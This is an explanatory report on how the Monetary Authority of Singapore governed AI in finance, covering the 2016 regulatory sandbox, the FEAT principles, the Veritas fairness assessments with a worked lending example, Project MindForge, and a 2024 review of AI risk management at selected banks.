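# The Monetary Authority of Singapore and AI in finance, 2016–2025

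## The fintech group and the 2016 regulatory sandbox

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and also regulates its banks, insurers, capital markets and payment firms, jobs that many countries split between several agencies. In 2015 it founded a group for financial technology, or fintech, and in 2016 it opened a "regulatory sandbox", which let firms try new services on real customers while MAS relaxed some of its rules. Both steps came before its policies on artificial intelligence (AI) in finance, which it has built up over about ten years. In 2018 it published the FEAT principles, a voluntary text on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. It then worked with industry on methods for testing AI systems against these principles (the Veritas project) and on the risks of generative AI (Project MindForge). On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines on AI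 risk management, which start to apply on 7 October 2027.

Section 4 of the *Monetary Authority of Singapore Act* gives MAS the tasks of supervising the financial sector and developing Singapore as a financial centre. MAS therefore wants banks to adopt AI and must also judge whether they do so safely. It thinks the two aims are compatible, within limits. In its 2010 monograph *Tenets of Effective Regulation*, MAS rejected a regime so strict that no firm could fail, because this would raise costs and hold back innovation "without the assurance that it would be effective". The monograph also distinguishes between regulation, which is making legally enforceable rules, and supervision, which is monitoring how a firm runs itself and manages its risks.

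### The instruments and their force

MAS has published its own explanation of the instruments it uses, which AML-CFT, a website on money-laundering rules, reproduces. The main ones, from the strongest to the weakest, are these:

| Instrument | What it is for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Laws that Parliament passes, such as the Banking Act | Full force of law |
| Regulations and other subsidiary legislation | Spelling out an Act's requirements in detail | Force of law; a breach may be a crime |
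| Notices | Requirements for a whole class of firms | Binding; MAS can make a breach a crime |
| Guidelines | Principles or best-practice standards of conduct | Not binding; a breach is no crime and brings no civil penalty |
| Circulars | Information for firms or the public | None |

A bank that ignores a guideline breaks no law, but MAS may trust it less. How well a firm follows guidelines can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, makes the same point. MAS often uses guidelines together with binding rules. For example, its notices on money laundering bind each type of firm, and a separate set of guidelines explains how to apply each notice.

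MAS's classification has no separate category for principles or information papers. An information paper usually collects good practices that MAS has found in firms. One on culture and conduct drew its examples from a survey and from talks with banks, insurers and capital markets firms. In a release carried by Mondo Visione, MAS told firms to use the paper alongside its guidelines on the subject. The FEAT principles are similarly soft, since MAS made them voluntary.

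MAS acknowledged in its monograph that flexible rules have a drawback. Firms frequently told it that they would rather have clear rules, because a vague standard leaves them guessing about their legal risk and what their competitors can get away with.

### The fintech group, the data group and their successors

The FinTech and Innovation Group (FTIG) started work on 1 August 2015. It was to write both regulatory policies and development strategies for technology in finance, according to finews.asia's *Singapore MAS Sets Up New FinTech And Innovation Group*. MAS hired Sopnendu Mohanty to head it, with the new title of Chief FinTech Officer. He came from Citibank, where he had run a global network of consumer innovation labs.

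FTIG had three offices. One made policy on payments and other technology solutions, and another dealt with infrastructure, including cloud computing and big data, according to MLex's 2015 summary of the plan, *Monetary Authority of Singapore to launch new FinTech & Innovation Group*. The third, a Technology Innovation Lab under Roy Teo, looked for promising new technologies and tested them with industry, according to GovInsider's *Singapore central bank sets up new fintech innovation lab*. None of the three was an AI office. From May 2016, Mohanty also jointly led a FinTech Office that brought together several government agencies to promote Singapore as a fintech hub, according to Mondo Visione's *New FinTech Office* (2016).

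Machine-learning expertise came to MAS through a separate Data Analytics Group, formed on 15 March 2017. It was led by MAS's first Chief Data Officer, David Hardoon, who had a doctorate in machine learning and had co-founded an analytics company. He reported to the deputy managing director for financial supervision, according to The Asian Banker's *MAS sets up Data Analytics Group*. The group was to improve MAS's own use of data, sharpen its supervision and make compliance cheaper for firms. One of its units, SupTech (supervisory technology), analysed supervisory data, and MAS also planned for it to work with FTIG to promote data analytics in the industry, according to OpenGov Asia.

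Some of this was already in use by the end of that year. Ravi Menon, then managing director of MAS, described two systems in a November 2017 speech, *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0*. The first looked for trading accounts that might be acting together to manipulate share prices. The second, still in development, was to go through the 3,000 suspicious transaction reports that firms filed each month.

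Hardoon later gave up the data post to become MAS's special adviser on AI. He now reported to Jacqueline Loh, the deputy managing director for markets and development, and worked closely with Mohanty and FTIG, as finews.asia reported in *MAS Chief Data Officer Moves To Newly Created Role*. Vincent Loy, who headed the technology group, became interim Chief Data Officer. MAS said the adviser role was meant to spread the use of AI in finance, as it had done with fintech.

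Hardoon gets most of the credit for the early AI strategy. The Milken Institute's profile *David Hardoon* says he led its development across his two posts. When Standard Chartered later hired him, it said he had played a pivotal part in the strategy and in promoting AI in line with the FEAT principles, according to FX News Group's *Standard Chartered appoints David Hardoon as Global Head of AI Enablement*. Profiles and hiring announcements tend to be generous, but these fit the organisation chart, on which AI began under supervision and then moved to development.

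Mohanty stayed as Chief FinTech Officer until he left in 2025, and MAS named a successor. By 2026, MAS also had a financial infrastructure and AI office under Alan Lim.

In June 2026 MAS announced the Future of Finance Institute, created to combine its joint projects with industry on AI and on tokenisation (recording assets as digital tokens). The institute's board members come from MAS, financial institutions, technology firms and universities. Xinhua's *Singapore launches institute to drive AI finance innovation* (2026) lists its four lines of work: a hub for case studies and guidance, an "innovation garage" for joint projects, industry sandboxes, and toolkits for tasks such as managing AI risk. MAS remains responsible for policy and regulation, while the institute deals directly with firms.

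This formally separates two functions that FTIG had combined in 2015, but the separation is incomplete so far. The institute opened on 3 November 2026 with AI as its first subject, and its interim chief executive, Alan Lim, kept his job at MAS (Tan, 2026, *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*).

### How the sandbox works

MAS consulted on the sandbox from 6 June to 8 July 2016. It was concerned that firms might drop a new service if they could not tell whether it complied with the rules. In its announcement, *MAS Proposes a "Regulatory Sandbox" for FinTech Experiments* (2016), MAS accepted that some experiments would fail and said that the safeguards were meant to contain the harm to customers. It invited firms to come forward without waiting for the final text.

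MAS published the final guidelines on 16 November 2016. It had drawn on the consultation and its first applications to loosen several entry criteria, add examples and allow changes during a test, according to *MAS Issues "Regulatory Sandbox" Guidelines for FinTech Experiments* (2016). The *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) begin by stating that financial institutions were already free to launch new services without asking MAS, provided they had done their due diligence and broke no rule. The sandbox was for cases where a rule prevented a launch, or might prevent one.

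To get in, an applicant had to show several things:

- The service uses new technology, or uses existing technology in a new way.
- It solves a problem or benefits consumers or the industry.
- The firm intends to offer it more widely in Singapore afterwards, and is able to.
- The test has defined scenarios and expected outcomes, and the firm will report progress to MAS.
- The test has clear limits.
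- The firm has assessed and reduced the significant risks, for example through preliminary testing.
- There is a plan for customers if the service closes, and for expansion if it succeeds.

MAS aimed to give a first indication of suitability within 21 working days of receiving complete information. The full evaluation that followed had no fixed deadline, and the firm could revise its proposal during it.

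According to an annex to the guidelines, MAS would keep its requirements on the confidentiality of customer information, the honesty and integrity of the people in charge, the handling of customers' money and assets, and the prevention of money laundering and terrorist financing. It might relax requirements on minimum paid-up capital, liquid assets, financial soundness, licence fees, board composition, management experience and track record. Most of these concern things that a young company does not have yet. MAS might also relax its guidelines on technology risk and outsourcing, so a firm testing an unfamiliar technology could ask to be excused from guidance on managing technology risk.

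MAS set no standard size or length for a test. The applicant proposed a start and end date, the type and number of customers, and other limits such as a ceiling on transactions. It also had to estimate the largest loss the test could cause. In the guidelines' example, a fictional start-up with $1 million in new funding tests its service on 50 customers for six months. The firm had to tell customers that they were in a sandbox and get them to acknowledge that they had read and understood the risks.

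At the end of the sandbox period, the rules that MAS had relaxed applied to the firm again. A firm that needed more time had to apply at least a month before the end and give its reasons. It could expand its service only if both it and MAS were satisfied with the test and it could now comply with every relevant rule. Otherwise the test stopped. MAS could also end the test early if the firm broke a condition, and the firm could leave at any time. In every case, the firm first had to meet its obligations to its customers.

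Designing each sandbox individually took time, so in November 2018 MAS consulted on ready-made sandboxes for certain activities, including remittances and running some markets (*Consultation Paper on Sandbox Express*, 2018). It launched Sandbox Express on 7 August 2019 with a target of 21 days for a decision, the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2019) reported. A third variant, Sandbox Plus, is more streamlined, according to *MAS' FinTech Regulatory Sandbox*, a summary by Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB).

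### Who entered, and what it had to do with AI

Few firms have used the sandbox. In October 2025 the chairman of MAS, Gan Kim Yong, told Parliament in a written reply that MAS had accepted 19 firms, of which 15 had later obtained licences. One of the 15 had since stopped operating. The median application took about three months, including the time applicants took to answer questions. Sandbox Plus had approved no applicants, because most proposed technology that Singapore already had. Mondo Visione published the reply as *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question* (2025).

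A low number of firms in the sandbox does not in itself mean that it failed. OpenGov Asia, reporting on a speech by the minister Ong Ye Kung, said that by late 2017 MAS had received more than 30 applications and had told about half of the applicants that they could launch without a sandbox. Ong thought this reflected well on the ordinary rules.

At least one sandbox entrant, Kristal Advisors, tested AI. It offered financial advice and portfolio management. Such services usually recommend investments by fixed rules, but Kristal's used machine learning to study each investor's ongoing decisions and improve its recommendations. MAS set boundaries for a test with real customers because the technology was untested and the fund manager unconventional.

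PolicyPal, the first firm to enter the sandbox and the first to graduate, is a less clear case of AI use. Customers photographed their insurance policies, and its app read the text and looked for gaps or duplicates in their cover. Insurance Business called this artificial intelligence in *Insurtech startup PolicyPal is first graduate of MAS regulatory sandbox*. The research group CGAP, in its page *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, classed it as data analytics and did not give AI as a core technology for any of the five entrants it listed. PolicyPal needed the sandbox partly because it could not meet the licensing requirements on finances and track record. It ran its test from 2 March to 31 August, as Pinsent Masons noted in *MAS approves first fintech sandbox user*, and became a licensed insurance broker.

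The lessons MAS reported from the sandbox were about how to run sandboxes, not about AI. Ong called the sandbox a learning journey for MAS as well as for the applicants, and concluded that MAS should process applications faster and loosen the boundaries where the risks allowed. In the *Sandbox Express Guidelines* (2020), MAS reported learning that some activities are safe enough for a ready-made sandbox. The sandbox could have influenced MAS's AI governance, since Kristal was testing in 2017 and the FEAT principles came out in 2018, but these lessons don't show that it did.

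MAS was also likely to learn much more from the sandbox about start-ups short of capital than about the AI already in use at large institutions. A bank that adds machine learning to its fraud checks usually needs no exemption to do so, and therefore has little reason to apply. The 2016 guidelines also do not mention artificial intelligence.

The evidence favours the alternative view that the two efforts ran in parallel. In his November 2017 speech, Menon announced a S$27 million grant to help financial institutions adopt AI and data analytics and train their staff. He discussed the grant under talent and research, and the sandbox later, under regulation, as an answer to areas where "regulators will never know enough". He drew no connection between them. Hardoon's group also began in a different reporting line from the one he later joined to work with FTIG.

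A shared policy of promoting technology explains both efforts without one having caused the other. Conversation could still have had some influence, since the data group and the fintech group planned to work together, and Kristal's test may well have given somebody at MAS a useful example.

In 2026 the guidelines came before the sandbox, the reverse of the order in the popular story. Six weeks after MAS issued its AI risk guidelines, the Future of Finance Institute announced an Agentic Money Sandbox, where financial institutions will test how AI agents (systems that carry out actions themselves) make transactions in digital money within set limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore launches AI initiatives to strengthen financial sector* (2026).

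## The FEAT principles and the Veritas tests

David Hardoon, then MAS's Chief Data Officer, led the work on its first policy for AI. He and Hsieh Fu Hua, co-founder of the firm PrimePartners, chaired the committee that MAS set up in 2018 to draft the FEAT principles. Its members included people from the banks DBS and OCBC, the insurer Allianz, the telecoms company SingTel and the stock exchange operator SGX, according to Finextra's *Singapore's MAS preps guidelines for ethical use of AI and data analytics*. The committee sought comments from the industry in the second quarter of that year. Financial institutions, industry associations, fintech firms, technology providers and academics contributed views, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles To Promote Responsible Use* (2018). That list doesn't include consumer groups, although much of the text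 of the principles is about how firms treat their customers.

Ravi Menon announced the principles at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 12 November 2018 (Connected to India, *Singapore introduces world's first FEAT principles to promote responsible use of AI*). They were probably the first such guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018).

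The principles are for firms that offer financial products and services. They cover "artificial intelligence and data analytics", which MAS shortened to AIDA, so they can apply to an ordinary statistical model for scoring borrowers as well as to a neural network.

### The fourteen principles

Four of the fourteen principles concern fairness. Under the first, a firm's AIDA-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups "unless these decisions can be justified". Under the second, the firm should have a justification for using personal attributes, such as age or sex, as inputs. Under the other two, the firm should regularly check its data and models for accuracy, relevance and unintentional bias, and regularly review the decisions to see that the models behave as intended.

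Two of the principles cover ethics. A firm should use AIDA in line with its own ethical standards, values and codes of conduct, and should hold AIDA-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human decisions. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) called this a pragmatic approach, since no ethical framework for AI had worldwide recognition. The drawback is that a firm with low ethical standards for human decisions can apply the same low standards to AIDA.

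Five of the principles cover accountability, and three of these are internal. The appropriate authority within the firm should approve the use of AIDA, the firm should keep its management and board aware of that use, and it is accountable for models it buys as well as those it builds. The other two concern the people whose data the firm uses. These people should have a way to ask about a decision, appeal against it and request a review, and the review should consider any relevant new information they provide, once verified. PwC found very little guidance on how detailed a review should be or what would justify an appeal.

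Under the last three principles, on transparency, a firm should disclose in its general communications that it uses AIDA. If customers ask, it should also explain clearly which data it used to make a decision about them, how the data affected the decision, and what consequences the decision may have for them. A rejected borrower who doesn't ask may therefore get no explanation. Even so, PwC expected that full compliance would require significant changes to the websites and apps that customers use, and perhaps to the models.

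The wording leaves firms a lot of freedom. They "should consider" the principles when assessing or developing their internal frameworks, and should adjust what they do to the materiality of the decisions, meaning how much is at stake. MAS set no penalty or deadline. It also did not define "justified" or give criteria for it, so each firm has to decide what it means in its own governance framework, as PwC pointed out. Two banks could treat the same group of borrowers differently and both consider themselves fair under the first principle.

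### The three phases of Veritas

*Assessing AI fairness in finance* (McCalman, 2021) points out that researchers had already developed many mathematical measures of fairness, but designers had little guidance on how to connect these with general principles. Lachlan McCalman worked at Gradient Institute, a non-profit research body that helped MAS fill this gap through the Veritas project.

MAS launched Veritas on 13 November 2019, a year after the principles. The consortium began with 17 members: MAS, the consultancy EY, the state-backed technology investor SGInnovate and 14 financial institutions, according to MAS (2019). By early 2021 it had more than 25. The plan was to produce open-source tools for three uses of AI: customer marketing, risk scoring and fraud detection.

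The first phase covered only fairness in credit scoring and marketing. It ended in January 2021 with two white papers and open-source code (Corneille, 2021, *MAS announces successful conclusion of the first phase of Veritas initiative*). The second phase extended the work to the other principles and to insurance. In February 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 industry members, published five white papers and the first version of a software toolkit (MAS, *Monetary Authority of Singapore led industry consortium publishes assessment*). One white paper contained a checklist for firms to use while developing software.

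Small teams of members did most of the building. Gradient Institute's *MAS to create 'fairness metrics' for AI, analytics adoption in financial services* names the team for credit scoring, McCalman the one for marketing, and MAS those of the second phase:

| Phase | What the team built | What it applied it to | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fairness assessment | Credit scoring | United Overseas Bank (UOB), Element AI |
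| First | Fairness assessment | Customer marketing | HSBC, IAG's Firemark Labs, Gradient Institute |
| Second | Improved fairness assessment | Insurance underwriting | Swiss Re, Accenture |
| Second | Ethics and accountability assessment | Customer marketing, insurance fraud | UOB, AXA, Accenture |
| Second | Transparency assessment | Credit scoring, customer marketing | Standard Chartered, HSBC, Truera |
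| Second | Toolkit, version 1 | Automating the fairness measures | Accenture, Bank of China |

Almost all of these were either firms that would later assess their own systems or companies that sell technology and advice to those firms. The methods were more practical because the teams knew how banks validate models, but this also meant that future users of the test had helped to write it.

In the third phase, in 2023, the consortium grew to 31 members and released version 2.0 of the toolkit, which covers all four FEAT headings. Swiss Re assessed the transparency of an underwriting model, and Google applied the methods to fraud detection on Google Pay in India, according to iTnews Asia's *MAS led consortium releases toolkit for responsible use of AI*. A later version of the toolkit, available on PyPI, the public library of Python software, can convert its results into the format of AI Verify,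 Singapore's general framework for testing AI.

### How the fairness assessment works

In 2020 Sopnendu Mohanty, the Chief FinTech Officer, said Veritas would provide "a mathematical way to validate" AI systems against the principles, OpenGov Asia reported. The resulting fairness method is mainly a questionnaire that includes some mathematics. The people responsible for designing, developing and operating a system answer 18 questions, and an independent assessor then judges how well the system aligns with the fairness principles.

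The questions fall into five parts, which Li (2021), an MAS official, labels A to E in the presentation *Responsible AI, FEAT & Veritas*. Part A covers the system's objectives and context. The system's owners state its purpose, whom it affects, and how it may harm or benefit them. They must also state what they think fairness requires in this case, preferably at the design stage. McCalman calls this staking a claim, and the rest of the assessment depends on that claim.

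Part B examines the data and models for unintended bias. A lender's records may, for instance, contain few borrowers from some group or reflect unfair past decisions. IR Global's *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* argues that if data may always contain some bias, firms must take care with the output as well as the data, and adjust the output using human judgement about what is ethical and socially acceptable.

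In Part C the owners measure disadvantage. They choose one or more measures, explain the choice and calculate the results for different groups. They derive the measures from the harms and benefits in Part A, so that they do not simply pick a formula from the literature. Most standard measures count how often a harm occurs and treat every occurrence as equally bad, but a cancelled credit card may hurt a customer who is short of money far more than a rich one. McCalman notes that how to weigh different harms and benefits against each other is also an unsolved problem.

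Part D asks for a justification of each personal attribute that the system uses. One way to test whether an attribute is needed is to remove it and see how the results change, which the Veritas toolkit has a function to do. A removed attribute can still influence the results, because other data, such as a person's occupation, can partly reveal it. Part E covers monitoring after launch, since a model that was fair to last year's applicants may not be fair to this year's if the applicants or the economy have changed.

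A large bank may have hundreds of models, so the method adjusts the amount of assessment to each model's risk. The factors include how complex and autonomous a system is, how many people it affects and how serious its mistakes would be. A model used only for research might be exempt, while the riskiest systems get the full assessment. In Li's outline, the firm answers Part A first and uses it to adapt the other four parts. It then gathers the information, chooses its measures, completes the analysis and deals with feedback before reporting the results.

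### Case studies in lending

One published case study covered a system for marketing personal loans. HSBC, Firemark Labs and Gradient Institute used synthetic data because assessing a real system would have disclosed the bank's priorities, performance and customer profiles. To keep the example realistic, banks in the team also assessed their own similar systems internally.

The team reasoned that if marketing leads people to take a loan they would not otherwise have taken, the marketing system bears some responsibility for the outcome. They therefore compared the borrowers it brought in with "walk-in" customers, who came without marketing. Their measures included how much the system raised the default rate, overall and in groups at particular risk. McCalman describes the measures but reports no figures. The design is still instructive. If the team had checked only whether each group received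 the same number of offers, a bank could have looked generous to a vulnerable group while selling people in that group loans they could not repay.

The software comes with a second example, for credit scoring, described in PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*. The user loads a model that predicts repayment and names the groups to compare, here by sex and by marital status. The user also sets a fairness threshold (80 in the example) and specifies whose treatment is the main concern, here eligible applicants. The software calculates the measures, shows the trade-off between fairness and performance, and looks for the variables that contribute most to the bias. It also offers three ways to reduce the bias, such as giving some training examples more weight. If the user does not choose a main fairness measure, the software selects one, which is convenient but lets a firm skip the choice that the questionnaire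 was designed to make it defend.

### A worked example of two fairness measures

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans for two groups, A and B. Each group contains 1,000 applicants who would repay. The model wrongly rejects 100 of these applicants in group A (10%) and 200 in group B (20%), a gap of 10 percentage points.

How large that gap seems depends partly on how the bank expresses it. Reliable applicants in group B are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A (20% against 10%), but their chance of approval is 89% as high (80% against 90%). The model would pass a test that required the lower approval chance to be at least 80% of the higher one, but it would fail a test that allowed a gap of at most 5 percentage points.

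Suppose the bank closes the gap by adjusting the model until it rejects 100 reliable applicants in each group. Suppose also that another 250 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B would default, and that the adjusted model mistakenly approves 10% of them in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would default | 250 | 1,000 |
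| Approved, and would repay | 900 | 900 |
| Approved, but would default | 25 | 100 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 925 of 1,250 (74%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |

The model now makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but it approves 74% of group A and 50% of group B. Even a model that made no mistakes would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B, because those are the shares who would repay.

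The bank could require equal approval rates instead. To raise group B's rate to 74%, it would have to approve 480 more people. Only 100 of the applicants it had rejected would repay, so at least 380 of the new borrowers would default, which would harm them as well as the bank. Alternatively, it could lower group A's rate to 50%, or 625 approvals. It would then reject at least 375 reliable applicants in group A, compared with 100 in group B, so the gap it had closed would reopen, this time to group A's disadvantage.

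Both measures are defensible. Equal error rates protect people who would repay from being turned away because of their group. Equal approval rates make more sense to someone who thinks that past unfairness caused the difference in repayment and that lenders should not pass it on. A real bank also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate some of the numbers in the table.

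This is the main reason why Veritas does not prescribe a measure. McCalman argues that each measure implies an ethical position and that no general method could list the right choice for every situation. France's supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR (2026), later came to a similar view. It offers reference points for choosing measures and thresholds but says that the choices "cannot be entirely standardised". The example supports McCalman and the ACPR on the choice of measure, but it does not show that the bank should make that choice.

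### Uptake, and who checks the result

There is some evidence that firms used the methods. In the first phase, the developers applied the fairness assessment to systems already in use at two large banks, according to Gradient Institute's *Using harms and benefits to ground practical AI fairness assessments in finance*. In the third phase, seven financial institutions piloted the methods within their own governance frameworks, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*. BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB were among the firms that tested the toolkit. The lessons from the trials were that a firm needs a consistent framework for AI, governance that depends on the risk of each use, and trained staff.

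These are large firms, and three of the four named had belonged to the consortium since its launch. Their pilots show that a willing bank with specialist staff can carry out the assessment. They are little evidence of whether a small insurer or payment company would try, or of whether firms would use the assessment routinely.

The more serious objection is that nobody outside the firm has to check the result. The method calls for an independent assessor, but in Li's outline the product is a "self-assessment report", on which internal stakeholders give feedback before any external reporting. The assessor can therefore come from another department of the same bank. The assessor mainly judges whether the system meets the fairness objectives its owners have stated, so if they set an easy objective, the system can meet it and still treat people badly.

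McCalman's partial answer is that the method separates the question of what is fair from the question of whether the system does what its owners claim. An expert can settle the second question. Customers, ethics panels, regulators or the public can dispute the bank's answer to the first only if the bank shares parts of the assessment. McCalman hoped that institutions would begin to publish their assessments, but the principles did not require them to.

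On 30 June 2022, MAS published its own review of how certain financial institutions had implemented the fairness principles. The review examined whether their policies and governance frameworks met the fairness objectives and how well these worked in actual uses of AI, according to DataGuidance's *Singapore*. It ended with recommendations, according to IAPP's *Singapore financial regulator reviews AI fairness principles*. This outside check weakens the objection, but it covered only selected firms and came more than three years after the principles.

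MAS explained its approach mostly in terms of trust and adoption. Hardoon argued at the launch of Veritas that the financial industry needed good governance to adopt AI at all, and Mohanty likewise called responsible use a prerequisite for wider adoption. Hsieh wanted the industry to have a common benchmark. Working with firms also made sense because no country had yet made particular fairness measures compulsory, and it was unclear whether any should. A binding rule in 2018 would have had to either choose a measure too early or attach a penalty to the existing "justified" standard.

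That is a good argument for starting with voluntary principles but a weaker one for keeping the assessments private, since MAS could have asked firms to publish their fairness objectives without dictating them. Hardoon described the principles as a first step. In 2018 PwC suggested that they could serve as a rough blueprint for regulation, which it thought might be a few years away. In its 2025 draft AI risk guidelines, MAS expected firms to define what counts as a "fair" outcome, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

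## Generative AI, Project MindForge and the 2024 review of banks

The Veritas fairness tests work best on a model that produces a score or a yes-or-no decision, because a bank can count the model's errors. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, which is often hard to mark right or wrong. Banks became much more interested in generative AI after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. MAS responded by writing guidance with firms in Project MindForge and by examining how selected banks managed their AI.

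### Why the older tests were not enough

MAS explained the new problems in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), the information paper from its examination of banks. One is that errors are hard to measure. A bank can test a fraud model on past transactions because it knows which were fraudulent, but a summary of a customer's complaint has no single correct version to compare it with. Text also varies far more than the incomes and loan balances that go into a credit model, so testers cannot foresee every input or output. Even if every sentence of a summary is true, it may leave out that the customer had already complained twice. Whether that counts as an error depends on how the bank's staff use the summary.

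Generative models also hallucinate, or produce false statements that look like facts. Banks told MAS that this was a key concern, especially where customers would deal with the system directly.

Relying on outside suppliers made the problem worse. Banks had often built their earlier models themselves, but most of their generative AI ran on models trained by other companies, which might not reveal what data they had used or how thoroughly they had tested the models. Under the FEAT principles, a bank was still responsible for these models, although it could not fully inspect them. If many firms depended on the same few models, a single fault could also affect all of them at once.

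A bank can use established methods to estimate how much each input to a credit model, such as income, contributed to a decision. MAS found a general lack of methods for doing this with generative AI, or for assessing whether its output is fair.

### The first phase of MindForge

MAS announced Project MindForge on 22 June 2023 as an extension of Veritas. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Project MindForge* lists the members of the first phase as six banks (DBS, OCBC, UOB, Standard Chartered, Citi and HSBC), MAS, the Association of Banks in Singapore, Google Cloud, Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture.

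The phase ended on 15 November 2023, according to Fintech News Singapore. MAS released only a summary of the white paper at that point and planned to publish the rest in January 2024, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS partners industry to develop generative AI risk framework for financial sector* noted. The full text, *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks*, came out in May 2024, by the account in Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. It grouped the risks into seven dimensions:

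- accountability and governance
- monitoring and stability
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and bias
- legal and regulatory
- ethics and impact
- cyber and data security

Four of these match the headings of the FEAT principles, and the others cover stability, law and security. Monitoring and stability included hallucination and models that are overconfident or out of date. The consortium also drew up a "reference architecture", a list of the components that a firm needs to run generative AI, whichever supplier it uses.

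A list of risks helps a bank decide what to look for, but not how much error to accept or how to organise the checks. The second phase addressed how to organise them.

### The second phase and the toolkit

The second phase brought in insurers and asset managers and covered AI of every kind, from older machine learning to AI agents. By October 2024 the consortium was writing a handbook for organisations at all levels of experience with AI, according to *Project MindForge Phase 2 Virtual Workshop* (2024), a notice from IMAS, Singapore's investment managers' association.

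The consortium now had 24 financial institutions: 12 banks, eight insurers and four capital markets firms. They included UBS, the digital bank GXS, AIA, Prudential, BlackRock and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves. Five industry associations also took part, as did Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

A short handbook for executives appeared in November 2025. MAS published the complete toolkit on 20 March 2026, in a release carried as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The executive handbook has 26 pages, the "operationalisation handbook" 173 and a supplement of case studies 23, according to Yeo (2026), in *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies*. The long handbook has four parts, which follow the structure of MAS's AI risk guidelines, then still a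 draft:

- **Scope and oversight:** how a firm sets up its governance of AI and who is responsible for overseeing it.
- **AI risk management:** how it finds out where it uses AI, judges how much each use matters and keeps an inventory.
- **AI life cycle management:** which controls it applies from the first design to changes after launch.
- **Enablers:** the skills, infrastructure and other resources it needs for all this.

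The executive handbook sets out 17 "considerations". Before launching a system, for instance, a firm should build in guardrails (limits and filters on what it can take in or produce), test the system, and prepare a monitoring plan and a fallback. The firm should also look for risks specific to AI when it takes on a supplier's product. Linklaters notes the emphasis on proportionality, meaning that how much a firm does should depend on its business, its use of AI and its appetite for risk.

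MAS also announced a follow-up workgroup of MindForge members and other practitioners. The workgroup is part of BuildFin.ai, a programme in which technology providers, research institutes and financial institutions work on shared problems. It is to produce more resources for applying the guidance and develop ways to manage newer risks, such as those from AI agents. MAS will update the long handbook to reflect its supervisors' expectations and the industry's maturing use of AI.

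### DBS and its coding assistant

The case studies in the supplement come from DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. One of DBS's examples is CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant the bank built to help its programmers write code.

According to Yeo, DBS evaluates uses of AI under a framework for responsible data use, which covers legal and security requirements, ethical questions and controls on deployment. The bank also rates how material each use is and sets oversight to match, and accountability extends to senior management and the board. It tracks every AI model throughout its life in a central repository.

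DBS used human oversight, strict data controls and a staged launch for CodeBuddy. These safeguards suit a tool whose mistakes are hard to predict. Programmers who review the suggested code can catch some mistakes, and a staged launch limits the damage from those nobody foresaw. Human review protects less if programmers come to trust the tool and stop reading its code closely.

Yeo mentions no setbacks with CodeBuddy, but other accounts point to two difficulties with DBS's use of generative AI in general. The bank's usual approval route did not give senior managers enough oversight, so it moved approval of these uses to a higher level, according to DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance*. Generative AI projects also took an average of 18 months to deliver value, later cut to two or three, according to a profile by the research firm Celent, which gave DBS an award for its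 framework. More than 20 uses had passed the bank's checks, and 9,000 employees received training in generative AI in 2024. These figures do not measure how often the bank's systems were wrong.

Code generation is also one of two worked examples in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), along with extracting and summarising information from documents. The handbook's cover is dated May 2025, but the association released it on 24 March 2026, four days after the MindForge toolkit, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*.

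The association's committee sorted more than 30 uses of generative AI in its members' organisations into seven categories, then identified the most common risks and matched guardrails to them. A bank chooses guardrails according to the features and risk of what it is building. An accompanying Excel file gives the stage at which each guardrail applies, along with specific controls. This guidance is narrower than MindForge's handbook because it covers only generative AI in banks, but a development team could use it almost as a checklist.

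### What MAS found in the banks

In mid-2024, MAS carried out a thematic review, an examination of one subject across several firms. It said it aimed to collect good practices for the rest of the industry. MAS did not publish the banks' names or how many it reviewed. The information paper refers to "selected banks", and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* calls them "key banks". MAS also disclosed little about its method, but phrases such as "some banks shared" suggest that it relied at least partly on what banks told it. It did not describe testing any models itself.

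The banks already used machine learning widely, for example to detect money laundering, estimate how many borrowers would repay early and forecast cash withdrawals. Their use of generative AI was at an early stage. They used it mostly to help staff and did not let it deal directly with customers.

The paper indicates only roughly how common each practice was:

| How many banks | Examples of what they did |
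|---|---|
| All | Monitored AI after launch; required developers to address explainability |
| Most | Made developers justify a complex model over a simpler one; formally assessed fairness where AI could significantly affect individuals; filtered the inputs and outputs of generative AI |
| Some | Built a simpler rival model to prove that the complex one performed better; tested models with unexpected or hostile inputs |
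| A few | Had a "kill switch" for critical systems; used the inventory to monitor risks across several models |
| One | Had independent validators check all its AI; wrote separate guidelines for each type of generative AI task |

Without the total, "most" could mean three banks or fifteen.

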